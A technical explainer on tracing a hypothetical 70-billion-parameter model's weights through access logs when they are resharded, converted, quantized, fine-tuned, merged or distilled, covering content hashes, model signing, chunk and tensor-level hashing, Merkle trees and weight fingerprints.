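# Identifying a model checkpoint across sharding, quantization, fine-tuning and distillation

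## Checkpoints, content hashes and access logs

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers store the weights in files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that wants to keep a model private restricts who may read the files and logs each time someone does.

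Such a log is useful only if an auditor can tell which model each file held. This is difficult because engineers split weight files, convert them to other formats, compress them and train the model further, and each step produces files with different contents. The usual way to identify a file is by its content hash, a short code computed from the file's exact bytes, so changing any byte changes the code. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, K, wants to know where K has gone.

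### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in training. It consists mainly of the model's weights, which are stored as named arrays of numbers called tensors. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building these models, the saved object is a dictionary that maps each layer to its tensor, as Inkawhich explains in *Saving and Loading Models* (2018). A typical entry maps a name like "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" to a large matrix.

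Hugging Face's guide *Loading models* distinguishes the architecture, or the model's skeleton, from the checkpoint, which is the set of weights for that architecture, and notes that people use "model" for either. A configuration file specifies details of the architecture, such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the activation function. Loading software builds the model from this file and then loads the saved weights into it, so the same weights may compute something different if the configuration changes.

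Each weight takes up a fixed number of bits. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the standard for large checkpoints, according to Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, who surveyed all the public language models on Hugging Face. Sixteen bits are 2 bytes, which gives K's size directly:

70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 GB

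At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same sum comes to 35 GB. mlsysim's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same two figures for a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and vLLM's deployment guide, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, puts the BF16 weights of a later version at about 140 GB. The 35 GB is approximate because compression tools often leave part of the model uncompressed. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, NVIDIA converted only the linear operators inside the main blocks of another 70B Llama model from 16 bits to 8, and the file shrank by approximately half.

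A checkpoint from which training can resume is much bigger than the weights alone. It also holds the values that the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, stores for every parameter, and training goes badly after a restart without them. For the common Adam optimizer, *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 more for a 32-bit master copy of each weight and two running averages of its past updates. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for K. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Inkawhich's older guide gives "2~3 times larger", probably because it assumes training in one precision throughout, which needs no separate master copy and adds only one or two optimizer values per weight.

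The checkpoint also contains some smaller items. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule. Running K requires none of this. K can therefore be stored as a 980 GB object or a 140 GB object, and anyone who takes the smaller one has the whole working model.

K is also usually spread over several files. During training, each worker saves its own piece, or shard, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the result as many different objects spread over many files. Hugging Face's library also splits any finished checkpoint larger than 50 GB, so it would save K as at least three files, plus an index that maps every tensor to its shard. Copies also accumulate, because training often fails. Han and colleagues cite 54 days of training at Meta in which 419 of 466 interruptions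 were unexpected failures. To guard against such failures, their own system keeps recent training state in a machine's memory and in a neighbouring machine's memory, and sends full copies to remote storage at longer intervals.

### What a content hash guarantees

A hash function computes a fixed-length digest of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It accepts any input shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits, far more than K's 140 GB (about 1.1 × 10¹² bits).

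NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the United States government's specification, states that it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message will "with a very high probability" alter the digest. NIST reissued the standard in 2015 with no technical change. It decided in 2023 to revise the standard, according to the page for NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015).

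For practical purposes, two files with the same SHA-256 digest contain the same bytes, whatever their names and whichever disks they sit on. Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. But if digests behave like random numbers, the probability that any two of a trillion different files share one is below 1 in 10⁵³. An auditor can therefore check a file against K using only K's 64-digit digest, without holding K, and nobody can recover the weights from the digest.

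Different hashes show only that two files are not identical. NIST's *Approximate Matching*, a page on file comparison for forensic investigators, notes that "they may be unrelated, or they may differ by a single flipped bit."

In the file format that Hugging Face favours, a small edit can change a file's digest without changing any weights. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies a file that opens with 8 bytes for the length of a header. Next comes the header, which gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the rest of the file holds the tensors' values. The header may also include free-form notes and end in blank spaces. If an engineer adds a few spaces or the note "exported on Tuesday" to the header of one of K's files, that file gets a new digest. An auditor comparing only the old and new digests could not tell this edit from the substitution of a different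 model.

This strictness is useful for checking that a file is intact, which is the job hashes were made for. A customer who downloads a model wants the check to fail if one bit has changed, since the change might be sabotage. Looser comparison is risky here because, as Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Approximate Matching*, NIST's reference document on the subject, a server program with a backdoor would approximately match the regular one. The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) signing format for models accordingly relies on exact hashes. As OpenSSF describes it, the publisher lists all the files that make up a model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), gives each one's hash, and puts a single digital signature over the list. NVIDIA signs every model version in its public catalog this way. When K is three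 files and a configuration, "the hash of K" should mean the whole list.

### A log entry and an auditor's question

A simple access log might have one entry for each time somebody accesses a file. Here is an invented entry for the second of K's three weight files.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | employee 4417, through the account "eval-runner" |
| When | 14 September 2026, 09:12:40 UTC |
| Which object | K/model-00002-of-00003.safetensors |
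| Which digest | SHA-256: 5e1c…a09f |
| Which action | read |

The auditor wants to know who has had access to the model K. The obvious method is to search the log for the digests of K's files. Every hit is strong evidence. If the log is accurate, a hit for employee 4417 means that the employee read those exact bytes, and renaming the file beforehand would not have hidden the access.

Now suppose that at 11:40 the same account writes a 35 GB file called "summer-test", which is K at 4 bits per weight, and that a contractor downloads it the next day. The log is complete, and its entry for the download has the correct person, time and digest. But the auditor's search for K's digests misses the contractor and gives the wrong answer, because no list includes the 4-bit file's digest.

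Ordinary work produces too many unfamiliar digests to treat each one as suspect. Wan and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 times in six months when jobs on ByteDance's platform needed to reshard a checkpoint, or divide it differently for another set of machines. A script that does this writes a new set of files each time. Wang and colleagues found 447,457 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in early 2025, more than 99% of all the language models there, and comparing file hashes identifies only exact duplicates among them.

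### Five relations between two models

Four operations besides splitting and conversion produce most of K's descendants. Quantization rounds each weight so it can be stored in fewer bits, and the exact original values can't be recovered from the smaller file. Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, for example by averaging the weights at each position. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, and the student can be much smaller.

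Suppose K's developer now holds a resharded copy, the 4-bit copy, a fine-tune for customer support, a merge of K with another model of the same shape, and a student with 8 billion parameters that started from its own random weights. All five are related to K, but in different ways.

Two files have the *same bytes* when every bit matches. A backup of K's three weight files on a second disk has the same bytes as the originals, and a content hash can confirm this.

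Two checkpoints have the *same values* when every tensor holds the same numbers in both, however they are arranged across files. K's resharded copy, for example, has the same 70 billion weights as K, but none of its files' digests match K's.

Two models have the *same function* when they give the same output for every input, even though their stored numbers may differ. This can happen because the order of the hidden units inside a layer is arbitrary. Write a simple two-layer block as y = W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the units. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The block now computes

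W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

which is what it computed before. An engineer could make such a shuffled copy of K in which a great many weights sit in new positions and the answers stay the same, apart from tiny rounding differences when the machine adds numbers in another order.

Two models have *common descent* when their weights go back to the same training run, and so to the same random starting values. K and its customer-support fine-tune have common descent because the fine-tune's training began where K's ended, even though its values and answers now differ from K's. In the fine-tunes that Wang and colleagues compared with their base model, most weights had moved very little or not at all. The 4-bit copy also shares K's descent, although rounding has changed its values and, slightly, its function. The merge has K as one of its two parents.

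Two models show *similar behaviour* when their outputs resemble each other over some range of inputs. For example, the 8-billion-parameter student learned to answer as K does, but it has a different shape and contains none of K's weights.

Breitinger and colleagues make similar distinctions for files in general. They distinguish matching on raw bytes, on the internal structure of a format, and on meaning, as when two image files look alike to a person. These levels correspond roughly to bytes, values and behaviour. Descent has no counterpart because it concerns how somebody made the file, and the file may not preserve evidence of that.

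Some of the relations imply others. Checkpoints with the same bytes have the same values, and checkpoints with the same values compute the same function so long as their configurations also match. Models that compute the same function behave alike. Descent and similar behavior, however, do not imply each other. Enough further training could leave a descendant of K that behaves very little like K, and two companies that train separately on much the same web text may end up with models that behave similarly but share no history.

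The answer to the auditor's question therefore depends on which relation defines access. If access to K means access to K's bytes, the contractor with the 35 GB file never had it. If it means access to anything descended from K's weights, the contractor did, along with everyone who opened the fine-tune or the merge. A rule based on similar behaviour would also count the student's users, and perhaps people whose model came from another company.

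## Sharding and file conversion: the same numbers in different files

A model of K's size does not fit on one GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs these models, so engineers divide its weights among many GPUs. They often change this division (resharding), which can produce a new set of files whose digests are not on the auditor's list.

How a model is split across GPUs depends on the job. One job may give each GPU a few whole layers, while another may cut every large matrix into strips. If machines break, or the next job has fewer of them, the saved pieces no longer match the available machines. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a pre-training job saves its checkpoint as 8 files, resumes on 6 workers, and later hands its weights to a fine-tuning job with 4 GPUs.

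Wan and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 reshardings at ByteDance over six months of work on text, image and video models. Of these, 1,870 were for resuming pre-training, 13,080 were for moving a model from one training stage to the next, and 19,844 (57%) were for evaluation, which doesn't change the model's weights. The figures come from one company and date from around 2024, since the paper was posted that year and published in 2025.

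### Saving by rows, loading by columns

ByteDance's engineers used to write a resharding script for each new case. The script ran as a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, split the tensors again and uploaded new files. This took about 31 minutes on average before a resumed training run and 10 minutes before an evaluation. The new files worked with only one split, so engineers could not freely reuse them.

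ByteCheckpoint, the system that Wan and colleagues built to replace these scripts, re-splits the tensors as they load. To do this, it stores each shard's description separately from the shard's numbers. The description gives the name of the full tensor, the shard's starting position in that tensor, its length along each dimension, the file and byte range that hold its numbers, and some details of memory layout. Each worker writes its numbers to its own three files, one for the weights, one for the optimizer and one for other state. The system collects the descriptions in a single global metadata file. At three files per worker, the paper's training run of a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs would produce 26,880 files at every save.

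Take a 4-by-4 matrix W:

```
row 0:   1   2   3   4
row 1:   5   6   7   8
row 2:   9  10  11  12
row 3:  13  14  15  16
```

Two workers save W by rows, each writing a file with two full rows. A later job has two workers that each need two full columns. The table describes the four shards, counting rows and columns from zero.

| Shard of W | Starts at (row, column) | Size | Numbers in file order |
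|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | 2 × 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Bottom | (2, 0) | 2 × 4 | 9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 |
| Left | (0, 0) | 4 × 2 | 1 2 5 6 9 10 13 14 |
| Right | (0, 2) | 4 × 2 | 3 4 7 8 11 12 15 16 |

The worker that needs the left half gets it as follows:

1. It reads the global metadata file, as every other worker does.
2. It compares the region it needs with the regions of the saved shards. The left half overlaps the top shard in 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the bottom shard in 9, 10, 13 and 14. The metadata also gives the location of these numbers on disk. At 2 bytes per number, 1 and 2 take up the first four bytes of the top file's data, and 5 and 6 begin at the ninth byte.
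3. It sends its reading plan to a coordinating worker, which removes duplicate reads from all the plans and sends the final versions back.
4. It reads its numbers and waits until all the other workers have finished.

Some training methods flatten the optimizer's tensors into one long sequence of numbers before dividing them, so a shard may not be a rectangular block of the original tensor. For example, a 3-by-2 tensor may be split into two runs of three numbers. ByteCheckpoint describes each run as two rectangles, in this case a full row and a single number.

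If the later job saves its two halves of W, it writes the files in the last two rows of the table. Either pair of files is enough to rebuild W exactly, but all four files contain different bytes, so their digests differ. Digests can differ even when W is saved in a single file, because one program may write it row by row (1 2 3 4 5 …) and another column by column (1 5 9 13 2 …).

### What a storage log would contain

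Suppose an engineer uses a script to reshard K for an evaluation. The log then has entries for two jobs: the resharding job, which reads K's files and writes new ones, and the evaluation job, which reads the new files. A search for K's digests finds the resharding job but misses the evaluation.

With load-time resharding, the evaluation job reads the global metadata file and then all or part of K's original shards. It may not write any new weight files, in which case the log contains no unfamiliar digests and the auditor can find the job by searching for the original ones. New digests appear only when a job saves its weights under the new split, which evaluation jobs have little reason to do.

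Other features of ByteCheckpoint make the log harder to interpret. When several groups of GPUs need the same weights, each group reads a portion from storage and sends it directly to the others. A machine can therefore hold part of K without a log entry showing that it read that part. Naming the job as well as the machine in each entry would solve this. When saving, ByteCheckpoint may upload a large file as several smaller ones in parallel, which the storage system then joins by editing its own records. If the log records a digest for each upload, those digests cover only the fragments, and someone still has to hash the complete file.

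ByteDance also moves older checkpoints from fast drives to cheaper disks while keeping their paths. This does not affect identification, since the bytes stay the same.

### Signing the list of files

The OpenSSF signing format treats a model as a folder of files. The signature sits in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without altering or repackaging it (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

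Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signed list of digests, called a manifest, also gives each file's path. The signing program stores the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one small file. A recipient hashes the model's files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signs a small IBM model, deletes its configuration file and gets a "signature mismatch" on the next check. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine genuine files from different versions of a model.

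The format also lets a publisher record each signature in a public log. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of the signing software's first full version, says this helps a company notice if a rogue insider releases a model under the company's name.

K's manifest stays valid when the whole folder is copied to another disk or another company. It fails after any resharding or any change to a file's header. Renaming a file also breaks it, because each entry includes the file's path. The developer can sign the resharded copy too, but that produces a second manifest that shares no digests with the first, and nothing in either manifest links the two. A signed statement of how the copy was made could link them.

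### Matching pieces of files

Companies that store many similar files can save money by finding partial matches and storing the shared parts once. The simplest approach is to cut each file into blocks of equal size and hash each block. But inserting a few bytes near the start of a file shifts the data in all the later blocks, so their hashes change.

Content-defined chunking avoids this by basing the cuts on the data. A program moves along the file, computing a rolling hash, which is a quick calculation over the most recent bytes. It cuts wherever the hash fits a set pattern. Since each cut depends only on nearby bytes, an insertion changes the chunk around it and leaves the rest alone. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* illustrates this with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Adding "very" before "lazy" changes three of eight fixed six-byte blocks, but only one of four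 content-defined chunks.

Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* sets a target chunk size of 64 KB, with a range of 8 KB to 128 KB. At the target size, K would have about 2.2 million chunks. After the "exported on Tuesday" edit to the header of one of K's files, nearly all of that file's chunks would keep their digests. Git LFS, an older storage system that compares whole files, would store the entire file again. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* describes the same problem for a one-line edit to a multi-gigabyte model.

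An auditor could use the same method to search for K without looking up every chunk. To limit server load, Hugging Face searches its global index only for a file's first chunk and for the roughly one in 1,024 chunks whose hashes fit a further pattern. Whether a chunk fits depends only on its content, so the same chunks qualify in every copy. For K, that means about 2,100 lookups.

Chunks still match if an engineer spreads whole tensors across more files or cuts matrices between rows, because long runs of bytes stay together. Cutting between columns can break up those runs. Suppose each row of one of K's matrices has 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 KB in BF16. If four GPUs each save a quarter of the columns, the longest run that survives from any row is 4 KB. The smallest allowed chunk is 8 KB, so almost every chunk in the new files joins numbers that were not neighbours in the old file, and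 practically none would match even though every weight is still there.

Wang and colleagues took 1,742 models from Hugging Face, about 20 TB of data, and compared how much storage they could save by keeping only one copy of each repeated file, layer, tensor or chunk.

| Unit | Distinct hashes | Average size | Storage saved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 5,683 | 3,717 MB | 3.8% | 6,503 MB/s |
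| Layer | 63,878 | 306 MB | 7.5% | 1,290 MB/s |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 41.6 MB | 11.1% | 1,350 MB/s |
| Chunk | 221,818,920 | 0.085 MB | 12.1% | 52 MB/s |

Hashing by chunk found slightly more repetition than hashing by tensor, but it required nearly 500 times as many hashes. At these speeds, K would take about 45 minutes to process by chunk and under two minutes by tensor. The figures come from a 2025 preprint. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) published a revised version as *ZipLLM*.

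Wang and colleagues found that most of the repeated chunks were parts of repeated tensors. In one model they examined closely, the main exception was the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. They suspect that the fine-tuner added entries. This changes the hash of the whole tensor, but the chunks covering the old rows still match.

These percentages measure storage savings across a mixed collection, not how often an auditor would recognise a given model. A shared chunk from a large trained matrix is strong evidence of copying, but a long run of zeros is weaker evidence because two unrelated models may well both contain one. Shared storage also complicates deletion, since two files may depend on the same stored chunk.

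### Hashing tensors instead of files

A tensor-level hash ignores how the numbers are arranged in files. To compute one for K, a program would:

1. use the headers or metadata to join the shards of each tensor;
2. write out the tensor's numbers row by row, in a fixed byte order;
3. hash the tensor's name, shape, number type and values together;
4. sort the resulting digests by tensor name.

For the matrix W, step 1 gives the same 16 numbers whether it starts from the top and bottom files or the left and right ones. Step 2 puts them in the order 1, 2, 3, …, 16, so both pairs of files give the same digest. The sorting in step 4 matters because the common safetensors format does not preserve the original order of tensors. Wang and colleagues found that many models store them alphabetically instead.

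*TAO* (2025), a system for checking the results of neural networks run on other people's machines, uses nearly this procedure. It sorts the tensors by name and computes a SHA-256 digest of each one's raw bytes, number type, shape and stride (the spacing in memory between neighbouring entries along each dimension). A matrix stored by columns has a different stride from the same matrix stored by rows, so it gets a different digest. This is not a problem in *TAO*, because everyone works from the same agreed copy. An auditor who wants to recognise K's values in any layout should put every tensor in row order before hashing and leave out the stride.

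*TAO* sorts tensors by name but does not include the name in each tensor's digest. A renamed tensor therefore keeps its digest, though its place in the list may change. If the name is included, the digest also identifies the tensor's place in the model. Storing both versions takes little space.

Programs can hash a large tensor in parallel. The fine-tuning audit system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) flattens the tensor into one row of numbers, cuts the row into equal blocks, hashes the blocks simultaneously on a GPU, and then hashes the list of block hashes. Equal blocks work because a tensor of fixed shape has no inserted bytes to shift the block boundaries. Digests of the same tensor match only if everyone uses the same block size.

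*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes the digests after the model has loaded into GPU memory, so they cover the weights that are about to run, whatever files they came from. In tests, this was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. But the tests used one 48 GB GPU and models of up to about 1.6 billion parameters. K would need several such GPUs. If each held a strip of every matrix, hashing the strips separately would give digests that depend on the split, so the GPUs would have to assemble each tensor before hashing it.

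Gan and Ghodsi also implement a lattice hash, which combines digests by adding them. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, GPUs that hold different whole tensors could each compute a subtotal, and the total would be the same however engineers distributed the tensors. For this to work, each digest must include the tensor's name rather than its position on a particular GPU. Splitting tensors into strips is still a problem, because the blocks then contain different runs of numbers.

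### One digest for the whole model

A Merkle tree combines the tensor digests into a single digest. The program hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one digest, the root, is left. The root changes if any tensor changes.

Unlike a plain hash of the whole list, a Merkle root lets the developer prove that one tensor belongs to K without supplying the others. If K has 700 tensors, the tree has ten levels, and the developer supplies the tensor and the ten digests that its branch pairs with on the way up. The digests total 320 bytes. The verifier recomputes the branch and checks that it ends in K's published root. *OVIG* (2026), a system for verifying training, commits to checkpoints in this way. It hashes each piece together with its position number, so nobody can rearrange the pieces without changing the root. Hashing each tensor with its name instead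 works better for recognising K's relatives, because one extra tensor near the start would renumber all those after it.

The root alone cannot be used to detect partial matches. If an engineer fine-tunes ten of K's tensors and leaves the other 690 unchanged, the new root looks as unrelated to K's as any other. The auditor should therefore keep the full list of 700 digests, which takes only about 22 KB. *Sentry* can likewise return a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model, an option meant for fine-tunes that change only some layers. A match on a large trained matrix is much stronger evidence than a match on a short vector of ones, which many models contain because training often starts certain scaling vectors at one.

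Tensor digests don't cover the configuration, so *TAO* adds a second Merkle tree over the model's operations and their connections. If two copies of K have the same weight root but different graph roots, they contain the same numbers but use them differently.

### Where tensor hashes fail

Tensor-level hashes stay the same when a checkpoint is resharded, its files are renamed, its headers are edited, or it is converted to another file format that keeps the tensors' names and number types. Some converters change these. Conversion to GGUF, for example, typically renames the tensor "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" to "blk.0.ffn_down.weight". If the hash includes the name, the auditor needs a table of equivalent names for each format, or a second hash without the name.

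Some software also fuses tensors. A standard attention layer has separate query, key and value matrices, and software that runs models often stacks the three into one so the GPU can do a single multiplication. The numbers are unchanged, but the stacked matrix's digest matches none of the three original digests. An auditor who knows the stacking rule can split the matrix and hash the pieces. Content-defined chunks work better here than whole-tensor digests, because simple stacking by rows leaves long runs of bytes intact.

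Changing the number format can change every digest. Converting K from BF16 to the 32-bit format FP32 doubles its size to 280 GB but loses nothing, because an FP32 number is a BF16 number with 16 more bits at the end. The conversion fills those bits with zeros, so converting back restores the original exactly. The digests still differ because the bytes do. The auditor can solve this by converting every tensor to FP32 before hashing and leaving the number type out of the hashed data.

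A lossy conversion has no such remedy, even if it changes very little. FP16, another common 16-bit format, stores ordinary values more precisely than BF16 but covers a narrower range. Every BF16 number between about 0.0000076 and 65,000 in size has an exact FP16 equivalent, but many smaller ones must be rounded. Suppose K's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues observed for base models. Then only about 3 weights in 10,000 are small enough that they might be rounded. That is still about 60,000 weights in a matrix of 200 million, and changing one is enough to change the matrix's digest. The FP16 copy of K would be almost identical to the original, but an auditor with only digests would probably find no large matrix in common.

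### Reordered hidden units

Reordering the hidden units of the simple two-layer block earlier left its output unchanged. The same holds for the block in many current language models, which has three matrices, G, U and D, and computes

y = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x and σ are as before and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers position by position. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D.

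Let the matrix π reorder the units and πᵀ undo the change. Since ⊙, like σ, treats each unit separately, replacing G with πG, U with πU and D with Dπᵀ gives

Dπᵀ(σ(πGx) ⊙ πUx) = Dπᵀπ(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

which is the original output.

Suppose there are two hidden units, σ leaves positive numbers unchanged, and an input gives Gx = (1, 1) and Ux = (2, 3). The elementwise product of σ(Gx) and Ux is (2, 3). If D = (1, 10), the output is 1 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 32. Swapping the units changes the product to (3, 2) and D to (10, 1), so the output is 10 × 3 + 1 × 2, which is still 32. The weights have the same values, but the entries of D and the rows of G and U have changed places.

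The tensor-level hashes of all three matrices therefore change. The auditor cannot list every possible result in advance, because if a block of K has 28,672 hidden units, the number of possible orders has more than 115,000 digits. When an engineer reorders only these blocks, the embeddings and attention matrices still match K's digests, which is another reason to keep the full list of digests as well as the root.

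If only the order of the hidden units has changed, the auditor can still check for an exact match by hashing each unit's two rows and column together, sorting those digests, and hashing the sorted list. Every ordering of the same units gives the same final hash. This works only if the numbers are unchanged, and some ordinary optimisations change them. Many models, for instance, multiply a layer's input by a vector of scaling factors before applying G and U. An engineer can multiply those factors into the columns of G and U in advance and set the vector to ones. The model then gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding, but G and U contain different numbers.

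People can also use function-preserving changes to hide where a model came from. To recognise such a copy, the auditor needs a comparison that does not depend on exact values, such as a statistical test of shared origin that still works after permutation.

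## Quantization and pruning: approximate copies

Quantization changes K's numbers, so an auditor can't find an exact match just by putting them back in a fixed order, as is possible after resharding or reordering. To link a quantized file to K, the auditor can either repeat the compression on K and check for an exact match, or measure how similar the file is to K.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

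Four bits can represent 16 integers, for example −8 to 7. The simplest way to fit weights into four bits is to split them into small groups and give each group a scale, such as its largest absolute weight divided by 7. A program divides each weight by its group's scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores that integer. To run the model, software multiplies each stored integer by its group's scale to recover an approximate weight.

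Take a group of three weights: 0.12, −0.53 and 0.90. The scale is 0.90/7, or about 0.1286.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| −0.53 | −4.12 | −4 | −0.514 | +0.016 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |

Real groups are larger. With 128 weights per group and a 16-bit scale for each, the scales add an eighth of a bit per weight, so K takes up about 36 GB instead of 35 GB.

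If a little more training moves the first weight from 0.12 to 0.13, dividing it by the scale gives 1.01, so the code is still 1. Any weight between about 0.064 and 0.193 gets that code. A 4-bit file can therefore make K and a lightly trained successor harder to tell apart. At 8 bits the scale would be 0.90/127, and 0.12 and 0.13 would get different codes, 17 and 18.

Quantization is less likely to hide small changes across a whole model than a small change to a single weight. A small change to a weight alters its code only if the weight crosses a rounding boundary, and the probability of that is roughly the size of the change divided by the scale. If training moves every weight by 1% of the scale, about 1% of the codes change, which is about 2 million in a matrix of 200 million weights.

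An auditor who holds both checkpoints can use this to tell which one an engineer quantized. With plain rounding, every original weight lies within half a step (one unit of the scale) of its restored value, so the auditor can check each checkpoint's weights against that limit. All of K's weights would fall within it, apart from tiny errors in storing the scales, but about 2 million of the successor's weights in that one matrix would not. The check can't separate the two if training moved so few weights, or moved them so little, that none crossed a rounding boundary.

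### How GPTQ chooses different codes

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. GPTQ, a common quantization method from 2023, chooses codes that keep each layer's output close to the original. It rounds a matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to offset the rounding error.

Consider an output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights 0.18 and 0.19 and the same scale as before. Plain rounding gives both weights the code 1. GPTQ also gives the first weight the code 1, which lowers it by 0.051. It then adds the following amount to the second weight, because this minimises the average squared error in the output:

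0.051 × (average of x₁x₂) / (average of x₂²)

If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the fraction is 1, so the second weight becomes 0.241 and gets the code 2. The restored weights then add up to 0.386, which is much closer to the original 0.37 than the 0.257 from plain rounding. If x₂ is always the negative of x₁, the fraction is −1, so the second weight becomes 0.139 and gets the code 1.

The averages come from calibration data, sample text that the program runs through the model. Two engineers who make 4-bit GPTQ copies of K with different sample text will therefore usually get different codes. The half-step check doesn't work on these copies either. For instance, when the inputs are equal, GPTQ restores 0.19 as 0.257, which is more than half a step away.

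### Repeating the recipe

If the developer recorded how an engineer made the 4-bit copy, the auditor can make it again from K and compare tensor-level hashes of the codes and scales. The record should include:

- the digests of K's tensors and configuration;
- the compression program, its exact version and any patches;
- the number of bits, the group size, the rounding rule and the tensors left uncompressed;
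- for GPTQ, the exact calibration text, its order and tokenization, and all the program's settings;
- the random seed, the GPU type and the versions of the numerical libraries.

The hardware and libraries affect the order of additions, which can change the last digits of the results. Plain rounding is easy to reproduce because it needs only one division per weight. GPTQ sums many products, and a tiny difference in a sum can push a weight over a rounding boundary. This changes the weight's rounding error, which then affects the columns that GPTQ has yet to round. To get an exact match, both runs need software settings that fix the order of these calculations.

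A match across all of K's codes and scales is extremely strong evidence that the file came from K or from a checkpoint almost identical to it. If the developer has such checkpoints, the auditor should run the recipe on them too. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the file didn't come from K, since one detail missing from the record could cause it. The auditor should count how many codes agree before ruling K out.

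Reproducible decompression alone doesn't show which weights a compressed copy came from. Sipsa Labs, which makes a compression tool, claims in *llama-3.1-70b-streaming-bpw5* that its 5-bit copy of a Meta model always decodes to a file with a fixed SHA-256 digest. If so, customers can check that they have decoded the copy correctly. But to confirm that it came from Meta's weights, someone would have to repeat the compression.

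### Measuring similarity

Without a recipe, an auditor who holds K can decode the suspect file and compare the weights position by position. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated random lists. For the three weights in the table, the similarity is 0.9999. If K's weights follow a bell curve, plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 128 weights should give about 0.99.

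Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.034 between unrelated models, against 0.906 between related ones. They left out GPTQ copies because the packed codes can't be compared directly with ordinary weights, so an auditor has to decode such files first. Direct comparison also requires every weight to be in its original position. When the researchers shuffled the units throughout a Qwen model, its similarity to the original fell to 0.09.

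Several newer fingerprints avoid this problem. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) compares the tokens that models are likely to produce next. It gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and uses the model's internal state near the last layer to list the 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one list, then averages the results across prompts. Two lists with 18 tokens in common score 18/22, or 0.82.

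The study tested quantization on two models. An 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.92 against the original, and a 4-bit copy scored 0.85. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.82. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22 in the study's main set of 32 models, so all three copies were easy to place in the right family.

Identifying the exact checkpoint is much harder. The most similar pair of different models in the set was Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version, at 0.81, so a 4-bit copy of the Instruct model was barely more similar to its source than the base model was. A high score also doesn't prove that two models share weights. Three pairs of Pythia models that developers trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, while three fine-tunes averaged 0.39 with their bases. Wu and colleagues advise against using the scores as thresholds for individual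 pairs or as standalone proof.

A fingerprint from October 2026 uses only the weights. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, analyse the matrix G from each layer's gated block. They compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and then:

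1. keep the 128 largest singular values and divide them by their sum, giving shares pᵢ that add up to 1;
2. compute exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the effective number of directions, which is 4 for four equal shares but only about 1.2 for shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01;
3. average the results over eight consecutive groups of layers, so that every model has eight numbers;
4. score two models by the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

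Reordering the hidden units leaves the singular values unchanged. Rounding adds small, scattered errors, which should have little effect on the largest ones.

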